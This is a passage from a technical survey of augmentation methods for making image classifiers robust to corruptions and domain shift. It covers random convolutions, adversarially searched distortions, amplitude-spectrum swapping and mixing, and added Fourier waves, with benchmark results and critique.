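One version leaves half of the training images unaltered. Another mixes each filtered image with the original in random proportions. Both can include a consistency loss over three differently filtered copies of each image.

With $k=1$, each output color is a random mixture of the original red, green and blue values, so only the colors change. Larger filters also mix neighboring pixels and alter texture. A 7-by-7 filter reaches only three pixels in each direction, so it can't move the outline of a large object very far.

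Xu and colleagues justify this with a result about random projections. A convolution turns each small patch of the image into three numbers. If two patches $z_i$ and $z_j$ become $f(z_i)$ and $f(z_j)$, the ratio

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\lVert f(z_i)-f(z_j)\rVert}{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}$$

shows how much the distance between them has changed. If it were the same for all pairs, similar patches would remain similar and different ones different, and the shapes they form would survive.

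With weights of variance 1, the guaranteed range for 1,000 patches is 0.01 to 5.8. In measurements on real images, the middle 80% of pairs fell between 0.56 and 2.87. That range still spans a factor of five, so the filter preserves shapes only approximately.

Random convolutions have a simple effect on spatial frequencies. For a grayscale image, and ignoring the borders,

$$\mathcal{F}(X*w)[u,v] = \mathcal{F}(X)[u,v]\; W[u,v],$$

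where $W$ is the Fourier transform of the filter $w$. The filter multiplies each wave by its own complex number, changing the wave's amplitude and phase. For the weights above and an image with three identical color channels, the average of $|W|^2$ is 1 at every frequency. RandConv thus favors no frequency on average, but a single filter larger than one pixel strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Gaussian noise, by contrast, mostly hides the high frequencies.

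### What random convolutions improve

Xu and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit collections and on MNIST-C. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Four other digit sets | MNIST-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation | 57.0 | 89.5 |
| RandConv, 1-by-1 filters only | 70.6 | 88.7 |
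| RandConv, filters up to 7-by-7, mixing and consistency loss | 72.9 | 91.6 |

Random color mixing alone accounts for almost all of the gain on the other digit sets, but its gain of 0.5 points on MNIST-C is too small to count because ordinary training varied by about two points between runs. Texture changes therefore seem to matter more for corruptions, although the last row also adds mixing and a consistency loss.

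On ImageNet-Sketch, RandConv raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 20.2% to 28.8%, or 30.7% with mixing. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 10.3% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.6% from training on stylized images. AlexNet's shape bias rose from 25% to 48%, or 55% with mixing. Here too, higher shape bias didn't bring higher accuracy, since AlexNet was less accurate on sketches with mixing (16.9%) than without it.

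RandConv can also reduce accuracy on clean images. On photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, a ResNet-18 had 88.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 83.7% with RandConv and 72.7% with RandConv plus mixing. The last figure is surprising because Xu and colleagues added mixing to protect accuracy on images like the training ones. Accuracy on the renditions rose from 33.1% with ordinary training to 37.4% with RandConv and 35.8% with RandConv plus mixing.

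In *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, Choi, Das and colleagues (2023) criticize RandConv's larger filters because they give distant pixels as much weight, on average, as the central one and can cover the image with artificial patterns. In their experiments, accuracy on new domains fell sharply as filter size increased.

Their method, Pro-RandConv, applies a small filter several times instead. For example, applying the one-dimensional filter (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) twice has the same effect as applying (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 once. The combined filter covers five pixels, but the central one has six times the weight of those at the ends.

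All the repetitions use the same random weights, because different weights at each step distorted the objects too easily. If a one-channel filter multiplies a wave of a given frequency by $W$, repeating the filter $L$ times multiplies the wave by $W^L$. After three repetitions, a wave with $W = 1.5$ is about 3.4 times as strong, and a wave with $W = 0.5$ has an eighth of its original strength. Choosing $L$ at random therefore gives weaker and stronger versions of the same change.

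Choi and colleagues also add random shifts to the positions where the filter samples pixels. After each pass, the program standardizes the image, gives every color channel a random contrast and brightness, and limits the values with a hyperbolic tangent. The method needs no extra loss or trained generator, and Choi and colleagues report that it is more accurate than earlier methods on benchmarks with a single training domain.

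### Searching for harmful distortions

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdversarialAugment (AdA), which searches for distortions that raise the classifier's loss. DeepAugment and random convolutions don't take the classifier's weaknesses into account when distorting images.

Let $c_\phi$ be an image-to-image network with trained weights $\phi$, and let $\delta$ be a change to those weights. The classifier $f_\theta$ trains on

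$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_{2,\phi}\le\nu} L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_{2,\phi} = \max_i \frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2},$$

where $i$ runs over the layers. The limit applies to each layer relative to the size of its weights. With the preferred $\nu = 0.015$ on CIFAR-10, no layer can change by more than 1.5% of its norm. The search starts from a random $\delta$ for every image and takes ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet. After each step, the program scales back any layer that exceeds the limit.

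A small change in weights occasionally ruins a picture. The program therefore also checks the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows. If the distorted image $\hat{x}$ is too far from the original by this measure, the program replaces it with a blend,

$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat{x},$$

and looks for the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies the limit. To save time, it tries nine values of $\gamma$ and fits a curve to them. The label stays the same, so without this check the classifier could end up training on images that no longer show their class.

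### The consistency result

Calian and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method is consistent, meaning that its error on future corruptions falls to zero as the training set grows. The proof assumes that:

- the distortions used in training include every kind that will occur later,
- none of them changes what an image shows, and
- the classifier is able to label all the distorted images correctly, and training finds the best weights.

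The same guarantee holds for an idealized DeepAugment, so it isn't a reason to prefer the adversarial search. If some images or corruptions violate the first two assumptions, the error rate is at most the probability of such an image plus the probability of such a corruption.

To check the first assumption, Calian and colleagues tried to imitate the CIFAR-10-C corruptions by adjusting the weights of EDSR and CAE. The average similarity to the real corrupted images was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE, where 1 means identical. Brightness and snow were the hardest to imitate. But this test only mildly penalized large weight changes, while training excludes any above $\nu$, so the classifier may not see such close imitations during training.

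### Average and worst-case results

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last two columns show accuracy when an attacker changes the pixels directly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C error | 2-norm attack, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | ∞-norm attack, $\varepsilon=2/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| AdA (EDSR) | 93.4 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 41.1 |
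| AugMix | 96.1 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| DeepAugment | 92.6 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.4 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 23.2 |
| All three | 94.9 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial training (2-norm) | 91.0 | 17.4 | 67.1 | 79.8 |

AdA alone performs worse on corruptions than either AugMix or DeepAugment. Adding it to both lowers the average error by only 0.16 points, a hardly meaningful difference, though the result was a record in 2021. AdA helps more clearly against adversarial attacks, but ordinary adversarial training is still far better at resisting them.

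Calian and colleagues conclude that random weight changes are not enough. Without gradient steps, the corruption error was 28.4%, almost the same as for ordinary training. However, they kept the random changes within the 1.5% limit. DeepAugment's changes are also random but much larger, and its error is lower than AdA's. The gradient search seems necessary only when the changes have to be small.

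For ImageNet, Calian and colleagues trained on 128-pixel images to save computation, so the mCE values below aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. "Four networks" means EDSR, CAE, VQ-VAE (a second autoencoder), and a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Accuracy under 2-norm attack, $\varepsilon=0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 82.4 | 15.4 |
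| AdA (four networks) | 73.2 | 75.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepAugment | 72.3 | 73.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepAugment and AdA (EDSR) | 73.6 | 65.6 | 42.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 71.6 | 70.1 | 16.1 |
| All three, AdA with four networks | 69.3 | 62.9 | 27.1 |

Here AdA improves the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix by seven mCE points. About three-quarters of that gain comes from pixelation, where the error falls from 64% to 36%, and JPEG compression, where it falls from 72% to 45%. The averages for noise, blur and weather change by less than three points.

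The JPEG result also depends on an unusually weak baseline. DeepAugment and AugMix raised the JPEG error from 56% to 72% in Calian and colleagues' setup, but clearly lowered it in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. Calian and colleagues' smaller training images may explain the difference. Part of AdA's improvement on JPEG therefore comes from fixing a problem that did not occur in the original setup.

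### Evidence on frequency sensitivity

Neither group made Fourier heat maps of its classifiers, so the evidence on frequency sensitivity is indirect. DeepAugment lowers ResNet-50's corruption error by 33 points on noise, 8 on fog and 10 on contrast. It therefore avoids the drop in accuracy that Gaussian noise training causes on low-frequency corruptions such as fog and contrast.

Calian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that the choice of image-to-image network matters. EDSR preserves high-frequency detail in the distorted images, while CAE and VQ-VAE remove it. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many points of accuracy each classifier loses under corruption.

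| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss on noise | Loss on fog | Loss on contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 34 | 8 | 20 |
| AdA (EDSR) | 93.4 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| AdA (VQ-VAE) | 78.3 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| AdA (CAE) | 75.2 | 2 | 16 | 18 |

The classifiers trained on blurry images lose almost no accuracy on noise but about twice as much on fog as the ordinary classifier. One would expect this if they had learned to depend on low frequencies. They are also much less accurate on clean images, since the blur removes much of the content of a 32-pixel image. The classifier trained with EDSR improves on all three corruptions.

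### Computation, storage and pretrained networks

The methods differ greatly in how much work they add:

| Method | Pretrained networks | Extra work | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandConv | none | one convolution per image | none |
| Noise2Net | none | one pass through four random blocks | none |
| DeepAugment | two | one pass per image and network, before training | two copies of the dataset |
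| AdA | one to four | several forward and backward passes through both networks, for every image in every epoch | network weights, at most 9 MB each |

RandConv's consistency loss adds to its cost, because the classifier then has to process three versions of every image.

AdA also needs a lot of memory because each image has its own set of altered weights. For EDSR, which has about 1.4 million weights, one set takes 5.5 MB. A full ImageNet batch of 4,096 images would need about 22 GB for the altered weights alone. Calian and colleagues avoid this by searching for distortions on eight CIFAR-10 images or one ImageNet image at a time on each processor, which is slower.

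Later work, such as the hybrid methods in *From Snow to Rain*, still has to balance cheap random distortions against an expensive search.

DeepAugment and AdA both require an image-to-image network that suits the data, and CAE's poor results on CIFAR-10 show that a network that works for large photographs may fail on small ones. DeepAugment also requires someone who knows the network's layers well enough to write distortions for them. AdA replaces these with a limit on the weight changes, so it can use any pretrained autoencoder. But neither method can easily produce changes that its underlying network can't, and most image-to-image networks are poor at changes that affect the whole image, such as rotation.

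## Swapping and mixing amplitude spectra

Random networks and filters change a photograph's appearance without much control over what stays the same. Editing the image's Fourier spectrum gives more control, because a program can replace or mix the amplitudes of the waves that make up the image without changing their phases, which are the positions of the crests.

### What the phase preserves

According to *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Oppenheim and Lim showed in 1981 that a signal's phase alone preserves many of its important features. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind RandConv) illustrates this with a photograph of a house. The house was still easy to recognize when every amplitude was set to the same constant, but it was hard to tell what the image showed when the amplitudes were kept and the phases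 were set to a constant.

A signal of four numbers is enough to see the effect. Take $x = [1,2,3,4]$, which rises steadily, and $y = [4,0,0,0]$, which has a single peak at the start. Their Fourier transforms have these amplitudes and phases:

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of $x$ | 10 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Phase of $x$ | 0° | 135° | 180° | −135° |
| Amplitude of $y$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
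| Phase of $y$ | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Combining the phases of $x$ with the amplitudes of $y$ gives the coefficients $4$, $-2.83+2.83i$, $-4$ and $-2.83-2.83i$. The first value of the new signal is their sum divided by four, or −1.41. The whole signal is about [−1.41, 0.59, 1.41, 3.41], which still rises from left to right. The reverse combination gives about [4.41, 2, 1.59, 2], which peaks where $y$ does.

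Each new signal also takes on the mean and standard deviation of the signal that supplied its amplitudes, because the amplitude at frequency zero fixes the mean and the squares of the other amplitudes add up to a multiple of the variance. Swapping amplitudes is therefore roughly like applying AdaIN to pixels instead of feature channels, but it also transfers how the variation is divided among frequencies. In an image, a program would have to clip the negative value in the first new signal, because pixels can't be darker than black.

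Phase preserves outlines because edges occur where the crests and slopes of many waves line up. Xu and colleagues compared phase-only images with the output of two standard edge detectors and found cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.79, where 1 means identical up to scale. Part of this similarity arises because phase-only images give every frequency the same amplitude. High frequencies are weak in photographs, so equalizing the amplitudes strengthens fine detail, much as an edge detector does.

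### Amplitude-Phase Recombination

Write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the amplitudes of an image and $\mathcal{P}(x)$ for its phases. Amplitude-Phase Recombination, or APR, trains on

$$\mathrm{APR}(x,y) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(y)\,e^{i\mathcal{P}(x)}\big),$$

with the label of $x$, the image that supplied the phase. It comes in two forms:

- **APR-P** takes $x$ and $y$ from a pair of training images. The program shuffles each batch to find the partners, so they usually belong to different classes.
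- **APR-S** uses a single image. The program applies two random sequences of operations to it, such as rotation and posterize, and combines the phase of one result with the amplitude of the other.

The two views in APR-S must differ in more than position for the swap to change the image. Copies of an image shifted with wraparound have the same amplitude spectrum, so combining the amplitude of one with the phase of the other returns the view that supplied the phase.

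### Do networks rely on amplitude?

The paper's motivation is that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on amplitude, while people rely on phase. Its main example combines the phase of a revolver image with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle image. A network classified the result as a jigsaw puzzle, although a person could still see the revolver. The paper includes a few more selected pairs like this but doesn't report how often networks make this error.

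A second experiment trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images that kept the amplitude or phase of only some frequencies. Accuracy varied more when amplitude was missing than when phase was. But the comparison is uneven because the program replaced missing amplitudes with 1. A typical amplitude in a 32-pixel photograph is about 8, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and low-frequency amplitudes are larger. Removing a band's amplitude therefore nearly removes its waves, including the information in their phase, whereas removing its phase leaves the waves at full strength in the wrong places.

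However, networks can evidently learn from phase when they have little else. Xu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on phase-only or amplitude-only versions of the four PACS domains. Within each domain, amplitude-only training lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 points compared with training on the original images, while phase-only training changed it by −4.7 to +1.3 points.

In *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) tested networks trained only on ordinary images. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, then combined the amplitude or phase of each attacked image with the other component of the clean image. A ResNet-18 misclassified 38% of the images with the attacked amplitude and 76% of those with the attacked phase. Ordinary networks thus seem to use both amplitude and phase, and the revolver example may be better evidence of texture bias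 than of indifference to phase.

### Results of amplitude swaps

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* reports CIFAR-10-C errors, averaged over four architectures, of 29.0% for standard training, 19.7% for APR-P, 12.2% for APR-S and 10.0% for both together. Using both also reduced error on clean images from 5.4% to 4.7%. AugMix had 12.5% error on corrupted images. APR-S uses AugMix's list of operations, and the comparison includes no network trained on these operations without the swap, so the swap may account for little of the improvement to 12.2%. APR-P is better evidence of the swap's effect because it adds no other augmentation.

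The table gives the paper's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The last four columns are mean corruption errors calculated from its rounded figures.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 80.6 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 82 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 68.4 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 69 |
| APR-P | 75.6 | 69.3 | 67 | 77 | 63 | 70 |
| APR-S | 75.5 | 70.5 | 62 | 78 | 64 | 76 |
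| Both forms of APR | 75.6 | 65.0 | 57 | 75 | 57 | 70 |
| DeepAugment | 73.7 | 63.1 | 49 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| DeepAugment and both forms | 73.6 | 57.5 | 43 | 67 | 54 | 63 |

The standard network starts from 80.6, four points worse than the one used for the DeepAugment results in the previous section, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

How much APR-P helps depends largely on whether a corruption changes the image's phases. Reducing contrast and applying a Gaussian blur both weaken amplitudes but leave the phases unchanged. APR-P lowered the corruption error from 79 to 58 on contrast and from 82 to 70 on defocus blur. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and zoom blur averages enlarged copies of the image, so both move structure around and change the phases. The error hardly changed on these two, going from 90 to 89 on glass blur and from 80 to 81 on zoom blur.

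This explanation fits noise less well, because noise determines the phase wherever it is stronger than the photograph's own waves. APR-P still lowered the error on Gaussian noise from 79 to 64. It also lowered the error on fog from 75 to 55, so amplitude swaps avoid the losses on fog and contrast that training with Gaussian noise causes.

The paper's Fourier heat maps are consistent with this. They use waves of norm 15, almost four times the norm that Yin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. APR-P made a Wide ResNet less sensitive at all frequencies, especially low and middle ones. APR-S reduced sensitivity mainly at high frequencies, and the network remained sensitive at middle frequencies.

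APR also helps a network recognize that an image belongs to none of its classes, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 88.1% across six sets of unfamiliar images with standard training, 93.1% with APR-P and 94.7% with both forms of APR. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the training classes, APR raised the score of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 40.9%, which is below the 50% expected by chance, to 62.3%.

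### Mixing amplitudes with a teacher network

Xu and colleagues thought that a complete swap might be too drastic to learn from, and mixed the amplitudes instead:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x'), \qquad \lambda \sim U(0,\eta).$$

The partner $x'$ can come from any training domain, and $\eta$ limits how much of its amplitude enters the mixture. The phase and label of $x$ stay the same. In the four-number example, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the amplitudes 7, 3.41, 3 and 3.41.

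Their full method, FACT, adds a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the classifier's. After each step, the teacher keeps 99.95% of its old weights and takes 0.05% from the classifier. The loss is

$$\ell(x) + \ell(\hat{x}) + \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(s(\hat{x})\,\Vert\,t(x)) + \mathrm{KL}(s(x)\,\Vert\,t(\hat{x}))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\hat{x}$ the image with mixed amplitudes, and $s$ and $t$ the softened class probabilities of the classifier and the teacher. KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The classifier thus has to match the teacher's prediction for the other version of the same image. This also teaches it which wrong classes are plausible, for example that a horse looks more like a giraffe than a house.

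The table compares several amplitude changes on PACS, in percent, for a ResNet-18 tested on domains left out of training.

| Amplitude change | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Swap low frequencies only | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| Swap all frequencies | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Mix all frequencies | 83.4 | 84.5 |

Mixing scores highest in both columns, but it beats a full swap by about a point or less. Results for single domains varied by up to about 0.7 points between runs. The teacher alone accounts for more than half of FACT's total gain, and swapping low frequencies adds nothing to the teacher's gain. As with MixStyle and DSU, FACT's gain comes mainly from sketches (69.5% to 79.2%) and paintings (77.6% to 85.4%).

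With a ResNet-50, FACT raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. This also exceeds Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tuned baseline of 85.7%, but the training procedures differ, so amplitude mixing may not explain all of that 2.5-point gap.

### Swapping only the low frequencies

Low-frequency swaps come from Fourier Domain Adaptation, which Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, designed for a different problem. They wanted to train on street scenes from a video game and then label every pixel of real street photographs. They had real photographs without labels, so they could give each game image the low-frequency amplitudes of a real one:

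$$x^{s\to t} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\big[M_\beta\,\mathcal{A}(x^t) + (1-M_\beta)\,\mathcal{A}(x^s)\big]\,e^{i\mathcal{P}(x^s)}\Big).$$

Here $x^s$ is the game image and $x^t$ the real one. The mask $M_\beta$ is 1 in a block around the lowest frequency and 0 elsewhere. The block extends a fraction $\beta$ of the image's height and width in each direction, so $\beta = 0.09$ replaces about 3% of the amplitudes.

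Yang and Soatto reason that differences in lighting and camera change an image's spectrum but not what it shows. Larger values of $\beta$ made the game images look more like real ones but produced visible artifacts, so they kept $\beta$ at 0.15 or less. With $\beta = 0.09$ and no additional loss, the network did 4.5% better than CyCADA, which trains a separate network to translate the images. Networks trained with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 were about equally accurate overall but did best on different classes, so averaging their predictions helped.

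The best size of the swap probably depends on its purpose. Domain adaptation aims to imitate a known target, and pixel labeling needs clean boundaries, which favors a small block. FACT uses no images from the target domain and aims to make the classifier ignore amplitude in general, so changing only a small block would leave most amplitudes available as shortcuts.

### Exchanging fine detail as well

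Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, combine amplitude swaps with an exchange of high frequencies. Their basic method, HybridAugment, blurs an image $x_i$ to get its low-frequency part $\mathrm{LF}(x_i)$, subtracts the blurred version of another image $x_j$ from the original to get the high-frequency part $\mathrm{HF}(x_j)$, and adds the two. HybridAugment++ also gives the low-frequency part the amplitudes of a third image $x_z$:

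$$\mathrm{HA}^{++}(x_i,x_j,x_z) = \mathrm{APR}\big(\mathrm{LF}(x_i),\,x_z\big) + \mathrm{HF}(x_j).$$

The label comes from $x_i$. Using the label of $x_j$ instead made the results much worse. As with APR, a second form uses differently augmented views of a single image.

The blur separates low and high frequencies only loosely. It uses a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, whose weights along one direction are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Even stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep 57% of their strength under this filter. The "low-frequency" image therefore keeps much of its own fine detail, and the other image adds to that detail instead of replacing it.

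On CIFAR-10-C, the pair version of HybridAugment++ had an average error of 14.5% across five architectures, compared with 19.1% for APR-P and 28.3% for standard training. The difference between HybridAugment++ and APR was smaller when each used both of its forms (8.9% against 9.8%).

Whether HybridAugment++ beats APR on ImageNet-C depends on which measurement of APR is used. Yucel and colleagues report an mCE of 67.3 for HybridAugment++ and 68.9 for both forms of APR, but the APR paper reports 65.0. On noise, the two measurements of APR differ by eight points. JPEG compression of the stored test files may be the reason. HybridAugment++ has higher clean accuracy than APR, at 76.3% against 75.6%.

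A stronger blur lowered the mCE further, to 65.8, but reduced clean accuracy to 74.5%. It also raised the error on ImageNet-C-bar, a second set of synthetic corruptions, from 52.2% to 53.4%. So the best cutoff for one set of corruptions may not be the best for another. Yucel and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer, Swin-Tiny. Its mCE fell from 59.5 to 54.8 and its clean accuracy from 81.2% to 80.6%, a trade-off similar to that seen in convolutional networks.

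### Adversarial and gradient-guided amplitudes

Tan and colleagues take the new amplitudes from an attacked copy of the same image instead of from a different photograph. They train on clean images and "adversarial amplitude" images, which combine the attacked copy's amplitude with the clean image's phase. The table gives percent accuracy for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 8/255 in the ∞-norm. The corruption column is the average over the five corruption severities.

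| Training images | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.1 | 85.4 | 0.2 |
| Both forms of APR | 94.3 | 89.1 | 0.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | 83.8 | 81.7 | 46.2 |
| Clean and adversarial amplitude | 88.5 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Clean and adversarial phase | 86.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that adversarial amplitudes improve robustness to both attacks and corruptions. In this table, however, average corruption accuracy is no better than with clean images alone, and it improves only at the two highest severities. With a weaker, one-step attack during training, the average rose by one point. The swap has a clearer advantage over ordinary adversarial training, because it keeps most of the protection against attacks and loses much less clean accuracy. Their clean-trained network is also unusually robust. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* lists 73.1% for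 the same architecture, so the corruption figures are comparable only within the table.

*D-GAP*, mentioned earlier for its use of gradients, works in four steps:

1. For a labeled image $x_1$, compute how strongly the loss reacts to each amplitude, $G(u,v) = |\partial L / \partial \mathcal{A}(x_1)(u,v)|$.
2. Standardize these values and pass them through a sigmoid function to get mixing weights $D(u,v)$ between 0 and 1, then clip extreme weights. An average frequency gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is a standard deviation more sensitive gets 0.73.
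3. Mix the amplitudes with those of an image $x_2$ from the target domain, using $D$ in place of $\lambda$, and keep the phase of $x_1$.
4. Blend the result with an ordinary pixel-by-pixel mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$, to restore detail that amplitude mixing blurs.

The method is based on the idea that a network has become too dependent on the frequencies it reacts to most. A high gradient could equally mark a useful feature, so the paper compares the most sensitive frequencies of different images. They overlapped slightly more between images of different classes from the same domain than between images of the same class from different domains. On a set of galaxy images, the overlap for the top tenth of frequencies was 0.555 compared with 0.545. This is weak support for the idea that sensitive frequencies reflect the domain.

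In an ablation on galaxy images from an unseen telescope survey, accuracy was 54.3% without augmentation, 68.2% with pixel mixing alone, 77.9% with guided amplitude mixing alone and 83.4% with both. Replacing the gradient-guided weights with a fixed low-frequency mask still gave 80.5%, so most of the benefit does not depend on gradients. Using gradients also slows training, with each step taking 90 milliseconds, compared with 63 for FACT and 24 for plain training. The low-frequency mask beat a high-frequency one on all four real-world datasets, which include animal photographs, tissue samples and bird calls.

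D-GAP reports 89.0% on PACS and 87.9% for FACT, but unlike FACT, it uses unlabeled images from the target domain. D-GAP also lists its network as ResNet-18, but its baseline figures are those Xu and colleagues reported for ResNet-50.

### When the amplitude carries the class

All these methods keep the label of the image that supplied the phase, which is a mistake if the amplitude determines the class. For example, a classifier might have to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. An image of vertical stripes varies only in the horizontal direction, so its amplitude is zero at the frequencies that make up horizontal stripes. Replacing its amplitudes with those of a horizontally striped image produces horizontal stripes labelled "vertical". Fabrics, ground surfaces and other regular textures come closest to this case. For objects with a distinctive outline, the wrong amplitude mostly adds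 a misleading texture.

The problem also occurs in milder forms on real datasets. In Yucel and colleagues' experiments, APR-P raised average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 95.0% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 72.9% to 70.3%. With 100 classes, more of them probably share similar outlines and differ in color or texture. APR-S, which takes both parts from the same photograph and so can't import another class's amplitude, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 76.6%. On PACS, FACT lowered accuracy on photographs from 95.9% to 95.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest that photographs contain useful low-level cues that the network learns to ignore. They capped $\lambda$ at 0.2 for Office-Home and at 1 for PACS.

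Choosing partners from the same class avoids wrong labels but reduces variety. RFC, an earlier method, exchanges high frequencies only within a class. Yucel and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-100 with HybridAugment, which pairs images regardless of class. RFC had slightly higher clean accuracy (71.9% against 71.1%) but more errors on corrupted images (48.9% against 44.0%).

Amplitude swaps can work even on images that look textured. In D-GAP's test on tissue samples from a new hospital, guided amplitude mixing raised tumor detection accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7%, while pixel mixing alone lowered it to 69.8%. The shape and arrangement of cells depend on phase, and much of the difference between hospitals is in the staining.

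## Adding chosen frequencies to training images

Amplitude swaps take their new spectrum from another image. A more direct method adds single waves of chosen frequencies to training images, the same waves that are added to test images to make a Fourier heat map.

A single wave puts all its energy at one frequency. Gaussian noise of the same norm on a 32-by-32 grid divides its energy among more than 500 waves, so each has only about 1/23 of the total norm. The single wave is therefore about 23 times as strong at its own frequency. The program can also set how often each frequency occurs. Most waves on the grid have high frequencies, so most of the energy in Gaussian noise is at high frequencies. Drawing the frequency uniformly gives low-frequency waves the same share as high-frequency ones.

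### Waves among AugMix's operations

Soklaski and colleagues added waves to the operations that AugMix chains and blends. They drew each wave's frequency uniformly and its direction, phase and strength at random, and limited the wave's norm to at most 2. They trained Wide ResNets with several sets of operations, all with AugMix's consistency loss, and averaged the results of four runs. The table gives classification errors in percent. The spatial operations are rotation, shear and translation, and full AugMix adds operations on pixel values, such as posterize.

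| Operations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Waves | 6.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial | 5.6 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| Spatial and waves | 5.9 | 11.6 | 27.5 | 38.6 |
| Full AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| Full AugMix and waves | 5.2 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 |

Waves lowered the CIFAR-10-C error by 8.9 points on their own, but by only 1.0 point when added to full AugMix. They slightly raised the error on clean images in every comparison. Adding operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as brightness and sharpness, did not lower AugMix's CIFAR-10-C error, so having more operations doesn't fully explain the gain from waves. Waves also improved calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

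Error fell by one point on corruptions but much more on the waves themselves. For waves of norm 2 on CIFAR-10, the average error fell from 28% with AugMix to 9%, and the error for the most harmful wave fell from 83% to 15%. At norm 4, twice the strongest wave in training, the average fell from 53% to 19%. The test waves had a phase not used in training.

### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, gave the waves a training path of their own. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation or AFA, treats each color channel $c$ separately:

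1. Draw a frequency $f_c$ uniformly between 1 and the image size, and a direction $\omega_c$ uniformly between 0 and $\pi$.
2. Build the plane wave $A_{f_c,\omega_c}$ with these values and scale it to norm 1.
3. Draw a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution.
4. Add the wave to the channel and clip the result to the valid range:

$$x_c^a = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_c + \sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big).$$

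The exponential distribution makes weak waves common and very strong ones rare. If the mean strength is 10, about 63% of draws are below 10 and 5% are above 30. Means between 10 and 15 gave the largest gains, but the exact value mattered little.

Each training step uses two versions of the batch. The main path receives the images with ordinary augmentation, and the auxiliary path receives the images with waves. Both paths share the network's convolutional weights but have separate batch-normalization layers, which standardize features using the statistics of the images that pass through them. The loss is the average of the two classification losses,

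$$L_{\mathrm{ACE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\hat{y},y) + L(y^a,y)\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ and $y^a$ are the predictions for the two versions. At test time, only the main path is used. Transformers with layer normalization don't keep such statistics, so they need only the extra loss.

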